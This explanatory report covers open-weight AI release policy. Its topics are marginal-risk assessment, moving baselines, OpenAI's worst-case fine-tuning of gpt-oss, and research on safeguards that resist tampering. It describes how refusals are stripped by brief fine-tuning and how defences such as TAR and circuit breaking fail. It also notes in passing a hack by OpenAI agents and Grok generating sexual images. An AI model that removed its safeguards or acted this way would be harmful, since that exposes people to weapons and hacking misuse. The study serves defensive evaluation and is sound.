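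The NTIA thought the evidence too thin to judge whether open models were safe, and wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict perfectly what future models would do. It acknowledged a gap in its plan to collect evidence first. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so they might find the evidence that would justify a restriction only after release, when nobody can retrieve the copies. The plan works much better for harms that build up gradually, where researchers can learn from one model what to expect from the next, than for a sudden jump in ability. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but developers and researchers still use the report's central test, marginal risk.

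### Arguments for open release

Researchers who study how a model works inside need its weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies regularly retire closed models, after which no one can repeat an experiment done on them. Safety filters also block some legitimate work. One group that simulated online communities needed a model that would write toxic posts, as real users do. But some research also needs the training data, which most developers keep private. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many academics lack the computing power to do much with a large model.

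Hospitals and banks value the privacy of running their own copies, but the same privacy hides misuse. Open release also saves money. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on data-centre graphics cards, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million at early 2024 rental rates, and everyone else got the models free. However, CSET warns that companies may invest less in expensive research if customers switch to free alternatives.

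Cheap models should also increase competition. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has accused some large companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments will require licences, which would protect those companies from open-source rivals. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), Widder, West and Whittaker questioned whether openness spreads power. Kapoor and colleagues cite that paper when they say that open models may bring competition to some parts of the industry but probably won't reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply computing power and specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that competition should increase among companies that build applications, but that the effect on companies that build models is uncertain. It also notes that a company can gain influence by giving a model away, because outside developers build on its tools, as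 they did with Llama.

The worry about power extends beyond competition to speech, because whoever runs a closed model decides alone what it will and won't say to its users. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered this a greater short-term danger than any catastrophe from the misuse of open models, because he expected AI systems to soon mediate most of what people read. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, presents open weights as a tool for activists living under authoritarian governments. David Evan Harris, whom CSET quotes as an opponent of open release, agrees that no single entity should be the gatekeeper to AI, but thinks that nobody can yet contain the risks of unsecured models.

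Supporters also expect outsiders to find flaws that the developer missed. They compare open models to Linux, an open-source operating system that a large community tests and repairs. Closed models can also hinder security work. After a hack by OpenAI agents in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the incident because its questions set off the closed models' security filters, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The comparison with Linux holds for finding flaws but is much weaker for fixing them. Linux users can remove a flaw by installing a repair, but an attacker will keep the old version of an open-weight model even if the developer publishes a safer one.

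### Arguments against

Most arguments against open release start from its permanence, because even the first serious mistake stays in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but they warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since the safeguards on those models also fail. The large number of sexual images that Grok generated two years later supports their warning.

Developers also lose the ability to monitor how their models are used. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. One reply is that many people rent open models from hosting companies instead of running them at home. These companies know which models they serve and could do some monitoring for the developer, though this would catch careless users rather than determined ones. Another reply is that developers often can't tell from monitoring whether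 a request is misuse, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same analysis of a program.

Safeguards trained into a model's weights can be removed, and as of autumn 2026 no method of protecting them withstood every attack. The NTIA took into account that people also get around closed models' safeguards, but still concluded that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

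The argument about rivals has changed most since 2024. At that time, American critics feared that China would fine-tune American models and so partly offset US limits on chip exports. Supporters of open release answered that the United States and its allies would benefit more, because most of the open ecosystem was there. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and American companies were adapting them. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* think that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing the gap between the two countries. An American ban on releasing weights would now withhold American models from Chinese developers, but it would not take away the models they already have.

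Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) raised a different concern, about the race between laboratories. Suppose the leading laboratory is a year ahead, and a safety measure would delay its system by six months. It can adopt the measure and still come first, but not if openness has shortened its lead to three months. Bostrom was concerned with published science and source code, so his argument applies to open designs at least as much as to open weights. He still considered the short-term effects of openness mostly good, and openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good in the long run as well.

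In *Open-sourcing highly capable foundation models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also limited their case to certain models. They accepted that open-sourcing had usually done more good than harm, but argued that some near-future models could pose risks extreme enough to reverse the balance. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Someone who holds both views might favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety builds up. Many experts recommend this, according to *Media Monitor*.

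The same article describes a public fight in October 2026 between Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Anthropic had just published a report on the hacking abilities of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Huang had argued in July that restrictions could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power in a few closed providers. Both men have a commercial stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that cheap models could leave more of the money spent on AI for hardware. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reports a similar split over an open letter, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Nvidia's position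 fits Widder, West and Whittaker's point, since the chip maker can welcome competition among models as long as they all run on its chips.

### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

None of these arguments establishes how dangerous a particular release would be. That is meant to be judged by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by closed models and other technology, such as search engines. Most commenters on the NTIA's inquiry endorsed the idea, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

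The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with smaller models or other technology, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. A new release would add no marginal risk of poisoning if a poisoner could get the same help from a search engine, ChatGPT or a model that people had already downloaded. The agency added that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

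Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure, adapted from how security engineers analyse threats. They tried it on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

1. **Identify the threat.** Say what the misuse is, who would do it and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
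2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, some of which bombard a program with random input until it breaks. They also had a natural advantage, since an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to cover them all.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find. They protect systems in layers, and many companies pay outsiders who report flaws.
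4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, both spotted the flaw, so on this example the open model offered nothing that the closed one didn't.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use language models too. Researchers had already used them to make a popular testing tool check more of each program.
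6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They judged the marginal risk of early 2024 models to be low, but the assumptions in the last step have since become more doubtful. In October 2026, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, a prominent advocate of open models published a reassessment, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

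The procedure does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people. People with some skill had long been able to make such images in Photoshop, but anyone could use a fine-tuned image model once somebody had shared it. They also doubted that new defences would help much. The counts of such models on Civitai, published a year later, support that judgement.

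### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one published study for each of seven threats and checked which of the six steps it completed. Only one study completed all six. The studies were weakest on the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk.

| Threat | Evidence of marginal risk | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scam emails tailored to the victim | None | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
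| Malicious software | None | Comparison with closed models or the internet |
| Disinformation | None | Whether cheaper text persuades anyone, and what it costs to spread |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information on the internet |
| Scams using cloned voices | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models |
| Sexual images of real people | Partial | Comparison with closed models and with Photoshop |
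| Child abuse images | Complete | Nothing |

As a baseline, the study of child abuse images had found that less than 1% of the abuse material on offenders' forums was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of that fraction came from versions of Stable Diffusion. It also identified harms that older technology had not caused on this scale. Describing one of these, Rishi Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) that police use abuse images to find and rescue children, and that their capacity won't grow tenfold to match a flood of artificial images they can't tell from real ones.

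The malicious-software row refers to Seger and colleagues' paper. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study with a low score can still be right, but isn't enough by itself to show that open models add risk. The scoring was somewhat harsh, since some of the studies never set out to compare open models with anything. Several of the 25 people who wrote the framework worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

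Still, the missing comparisons mattered. In 2023 researchers at MIT warned that people could get information on biological weapons from language models, but did not check what the same people could find online. RAND, a policy research institute, and OpenAI then ran that comparison. According to Stanford HAI, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. Those results came from the models of the time, and such studies go out of date quickly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open-weight models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

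When evidence is missing, the outcome depends on who has to supply it. The investor Martin Casado, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), wants governments to leave the rules unchanged until they understand the marginal risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. This rule is reasonable for products that a company can recall but harder to defend for weights, since the evidence may come too late to be useful. But restrictions also have less visible harms, such as preventing research. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost when a model is withheld. It also leaves out unforeseen dangers, and they chose not to consider scenarios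 in which an AI system takes control.

### The moving baseline

A marginal-risk assessment needs a baseline, and when the baseline includes the models already released, it rises with every release. Suppose that the existing risk amounts to 100 units of expected harm a year, and that each new model adds 7% to whatever risk the last one left. After n releases the risk is

100 × 1.07ⁿ

which comes to about 197 after ten. The figures are only illustrative.

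| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added to the previous level | Total above the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 107 | 7% | 7% |
| 4th | 123 | 131 | 7% | 31% |
| 7th | 150 | 161 | 7% | 61% |
| 10th | 184 | 197 | 7% | 97% |

Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but together the increases nearly double the risk. The percentage also hides that the tenth release adds about 13 units of harm, while the first adds only 7. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. This helps, but it doesn't stop risk from accumulating, since ten releases that each add 7 units would still raise it to 170.

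The *International AI Safety Report* warns that small marginal risks could add up, leading a developer to release something unacceptably dangerous without noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the problem worse for open weights. An open-weight model permanently raises the baseline against which marginal risk is measured, whereas a company can lower the baseline again by withdrawing a closed model.

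The doubling depends on each release going a little further than the last. Models that give people nothing new add nothing to the total, however many are released. Defences may also improve between releases and bring the total down. It also makes sense to use the moving baseline, because someone deciding whether to block the tenth release needs to know what blocking it would prevent, and it would not prevent the harm from the first nine.

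European transport regulators use a moving baseline without this problem. One of their principles requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one, so the baseline can only stay the same or get safer. A moving baseline lets risk grow only if each new system is allowed a small increase.

Developers of closed models make such allowances too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies in force in October 2025 and found that at least six companies measured risk partly against competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies let them weaken their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with less protection, on the grounds that their own contribution to the risk would then be small. Both attached conditions, and OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival. Microsoft counted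 open-weight models among the existing tools in its comparison. Google DeepMind could relax its security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security. Developers can therefore weaken the safeguards on their closed models in response to a single open release.

Williams and colleagues doubt that such a change would leave the total risk the same. The risk of misuse would stay the same only if wrongdoers already knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. Switching from a closed service to an open-weight model can be hard for someone without suitable hardware, so a company that relaxed its safeguards because of an open model could help people who would never have managed to run one. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, also increase with the number of people exposed.

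They compare the companies' reasoning to a case of asbestos poisoning. A miner works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

The most direct solution is to hold the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. In the example above, a rule that let each release raise the current risk by up to 10% would allow all ten releases. A rule that capped total risk at 25% above the original level would allow the first three and block the fourth.

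In practice, the baseline depends on which tools the control group has. Researchers measure what a model adds by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model. If the control group has only the internet, the result measures roughly what AI in general has added. If it also has the best existing open-weight model, the result measures what this release adds. The same model could score high on the first comparison and close to zero on the second.

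Once the third model in the example is in circulation, a fixed baseline can still block the release of a weaker one, which protects nobody and deprives users of its benefits. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure over time. By 2026, a control group without AI no longer resembled the people who might carry out an attack, and many of the defences of 2023 had changed. Reporting both comparisons requires little beyond a second control group, and would show whether small increases in risk were adding up. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers at least say which baseline they used. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found no baseline that developers shared.

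Alternatively, developers could judge a model by its total risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the safeguards for each category fixed in advance, so developers couldn't use a rival's release to justify a weaker standard. Expected harm is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, which leaves little experience to draw on. Williams and colleagues regard marginal risk as generally easier to measure for this reason. Someone must also decide how much harm is acceptable. A limit on the total for all models would raise a question of fairness, because the first few developers could use up the whole allowance, and open weights can't be recalled to free any of it. A limit in one country also would not bind developers in another.

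The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* instead sets the level of scrutiny by comparing an open model with the best closed models. An open release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. This is workable because capabilities are easier to compare than harms, but the threshold rises as closed models improve. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by three or four months, so few would get the strictest treatment, however dangerous both kinds became. An open model can also pose more risk than an equally capable closed one, because the company behind the closed model can still monitor it and withdraw it.

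Chen and Alaga also advise developers to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company with a closed model can do this by restoring safeguards or shutting the model down. With open weights, the risk has to be reduced by measures outside the model, such as repairing vulnerable software or controlling who can buy the materials for a biological weapon. Those defences need to be in place before the release that makes them necessary.

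## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

A marginal-risk assessment requires estimating what people could do with a model once they have it. The developer of a closed model can test the version it will serve, but someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can retrain it first, so tests of the released version may badly underestimate the danger. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained one of them to be harmful and measured the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), published the same day as the models, describes the experiment.

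### Why tests of the released model fall short

The developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated the potential for misuse from how often the models refused unsafe requests. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long written questions about creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scores roughly zero because it refuses to answer, but the retrained version scored higher than the experts.

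Besides removing refusals, attackers can train the model further in biology or hacking. Drug companies and security firms may do the same without meaning harm, since they would want many of the same skills.

Most people who download a model couldn't do any of this, but they don't need to. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the altered copy for everyone else to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates a few highly motivated users as a greater concern than ordinary users, many of whom lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious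 fine-tuning.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss for biology and hacking. They left out self-improvement because the model was not close to High in that category, and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

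The researchers assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss substantially further. To simulate the attacker, they applied OpenAI's own best methods to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

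OpenAI first made a version of gpt-oss that refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests but kept its abilities on general tests. OpenAI then made a biology version, with extra training in using a web browser, and a hacking version, trained on contest puzzles in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The paper only outlines the training, and the company did not release the altered weights.

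For comparison, OpenAI used its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. In biology, it used a copy of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. It also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

### Results in biology

| Test | Subject | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
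|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written questions on creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

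The retrained model did well on written knowledge but poorly at finding faults in laboratory work. It scored below the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that skill. For the study, OpenAI had also built TroubleshootingBench from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The procedures could not be found online, so a model could not recall or look up the answers. The models also fell well short of human experts on this test.

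SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in the model's original training, but this had no visible effect. The model did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the reduction.

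### Results in hacking

Retraining improved the model's hacking ability much less. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. The researchers also built five simulated networks in which a model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. None of the models, including o3, succeeded on any of them without hints.

The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as mishandling tools, wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

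An attacker can also just try again. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to a formula for the percentage of puzzles solved at least once in k attempts:

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, since the square root of 100 is 10. With p at 0.1, those hundred attempts would solve 65% of the puzzles instead of nearly all.

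By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. The researchers thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws in private. Needing that many would probably deter someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

### The comparison that carried the decision

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but did not significantly advance the frontier. They wrote that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

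The researchers compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate what it would add to what was already available. They gave this more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. But this comparison was not enough by itself to justify release, since gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench. A small increase was easier to accept because the retrained model did no better overall than o3, which was below High. For hacking, o3 was the only comparison. The case for release therefore seems to have depended mainly on the comparison with o3.

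That made OpenAI's judgement of o3 very important, and o3 was close to the High threshold in biology. It had already beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using, with ProtocolQA the exception. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology.

The comparison with open models was uneven because the researchers retrained only gpt-oss. For DeepSeek they had a partial substitute, Perplexity's Deep Research, which was apparently R1 adapted to use a browser. The other models would probably have scored higher with retraining, making gpt-oss appear to add less, so the uneven comparison was probably the more cautious one. The researchers also warned against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of open releases could reach High through small steps.

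### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to outside reviewers, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the model.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it and retested every model. It also trained gpt-oss on material closer to the test and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have. But it adopted only two of METR's six proposals for additional tests. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

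METR considered five of the urgent requests met and one only partly met. The partly met request was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them. The paper shows how gpt-oss compared with o3, but readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement that o3 belonged below High.

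METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR said its conclusions had not changed.

### Larger budgets and later tools

Some attackers may have more money than OpenAI assumed, and someone who intends no harm could also produce a dangerous version of the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights, which other people then develop further. OpenAI's study excluded this case, although developers of open models often build on each other's work.

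An attacker with the assumed budget might still do better than OpenAI's researchers did. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, although other research had found that AI systems are better at hacking when one model delegates tasks to others. They also did not train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their biology tests were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon, so the scores are only indirect evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory.

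The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but people can run them with better software and retrain them with newer methods. The study could estimate the worst case only with the methods of August 2025. Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release. For a model already in circulation, such tests can warn defenders but cannot undo the release. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

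The models used for comparison also go out of date. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. On a set of 70 narrow hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later matched closed models released only four months before it. A developer who now reports that a new model adds little to existing open models is comparing it with far more capable models than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues had expected this, and wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

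### What other developers test

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported this kind of worst-case test before release.

In May, RAND published a wider review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. They proposed four approaches suited to open models and checked how developers had evaluated 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Most families satisfied none of the four, and only one satisfied them all. That one was probably gpt-oss, given what Casper, who worked on both papers, had reported in March.

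Developers may have run tests they never published, but there is little reason to assume the released models would be hard to retrain. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a survey of developers, found that Z.ai released GLM-4.6, and Alibaba its Qwen3 models, without safeguards designed to resist further training.

In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI assessed GLM-5.2, from Z.ai's next generation of models. SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could be misused. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, so the hacking comparison between those two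 models must be incomplete.

The lack of refusals makes little difference to a skilled attacker, who could have removed them anyway. It matters more to people who could not retrain a model themselves, because they can get the same help without looking for an altered copy. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from TechCrunch, which first reported the assessment. It has since moved much closer to its critics' position. In November, it published a framework with Concordia AI that calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and recommends giving auditors full access to the weights and setting stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones. By then, Z.ai had let security partners examine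 GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

### Who can afford worst-case tests

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are costly and that developers lack shared infrastructure for them. A developer that gave its simulated attacker a budget of a million dollars would spend more than three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's post-training. It would also need specialists in biology and hacking, and OpenAI had easier access to them than a university group does.

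If governments required such tests of everyone, the cost would be hardest to bear for small developers, who are the least likely to produce a dangerous model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects more generally that US rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and let other countries lead in open models. Özcan and colleagues want openness wherever developers can manage the risks responsibly, along with public investment in the capacity to monitor and evaluate models and respond to misuse. Shared testing facilities would fit that proposal and spare small developers the cost of their own.

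Testing can also depend on how dangerous a model is likely to be. European Union law requires regulators to keep a rule's demands in proportion to its purpose. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* applies this principle to AI, with the aim of finding evaluations that give meaningful information about risk without burdening developers excessively. Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework scales testing to an open model's distance from the closed frontier and would allow simplified evaluation for models well below it.

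Distance from the frontier is a poor guide on its own, however, so the level of testing should also depend on how close a model is to a fixed danger threshold. In August 2025 gpt-oss was behind the best closed models, so a scale based only on distance from the frontier might not have required the intensive tests that OpenAI ran. Yet the retrained version scored about the same on average as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, and o3 was already close to the High threshold in biology.

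In OpenAI's tests, removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the gain in biology, and specialised training added little in hacking. These results suggest a cheaper approach for a small developer, which could first test its model with refusals removed and ordinary tools attached, then pay for specialised training only if the scores came near a threshold. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively before the experiment, which left an attacker less to improve, so this shortcut may be less reliable for models with less post-training.

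## Deep Ignorance and the search for safeguards that survive modification

Removing a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is one of the easiest changes an attacker can make. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little further training. Casper and colleagues, who reviewed this research, report that even the best safety training has repeatedly been undone within dozens of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights using one small batch of text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* puts the time needed at minutes.

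Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of model versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training comes late and changes whether the model answers certain requests, while leaving what it knows largely in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training only has to undo this wrapper to remove the refusals.

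Researchers have responded in two main ways. Some try to train the finished model to make its safeguards harder to remove. Others leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known attempt at the first approach is *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, its method, TAR, repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker might, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The researchers used TAR to restrict the model's knowledge about weapons and to protect its refusals of harmful requests. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, and called TAR the first method to withstand their rigorous tests.

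According to O'Brien and colleagues, two later studies by other groups found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing noticeably less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders run the attacks.

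One likely reason is that each method trains against a narrow range of attacks. An attacker can change the data, the settings or the kind of modification, and the defence may not withstand the new version. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data an attacker needs.

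### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, tested how much harder the second approach could make it. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

They did not use real weapons knowledge. Their target was the material covered by WMDP-Bio, a public test in which experts wrote questions about relatively harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. The filter had two stages:

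1. **A list of terms.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these topics. A program then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. It could tell a general biology text from one close to the target.

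The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. Running the whole filter took a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100s.

All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra scientific and instructional text. The strictest filter removed every document flagged by the list of terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final one. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of documents there, because the classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. The researchers had deliberately chosen to filter too much rather than too little.

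The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability, which covered common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and the 53 non-biology subjects of MMLU, the exam Meta had used to test LLaMA. The researchers caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

Measuring what the models didn't know was harder, because a model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

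For the main test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the target documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Those comparison models used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same kind of fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, so a company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is unlikely to restore it by accident.

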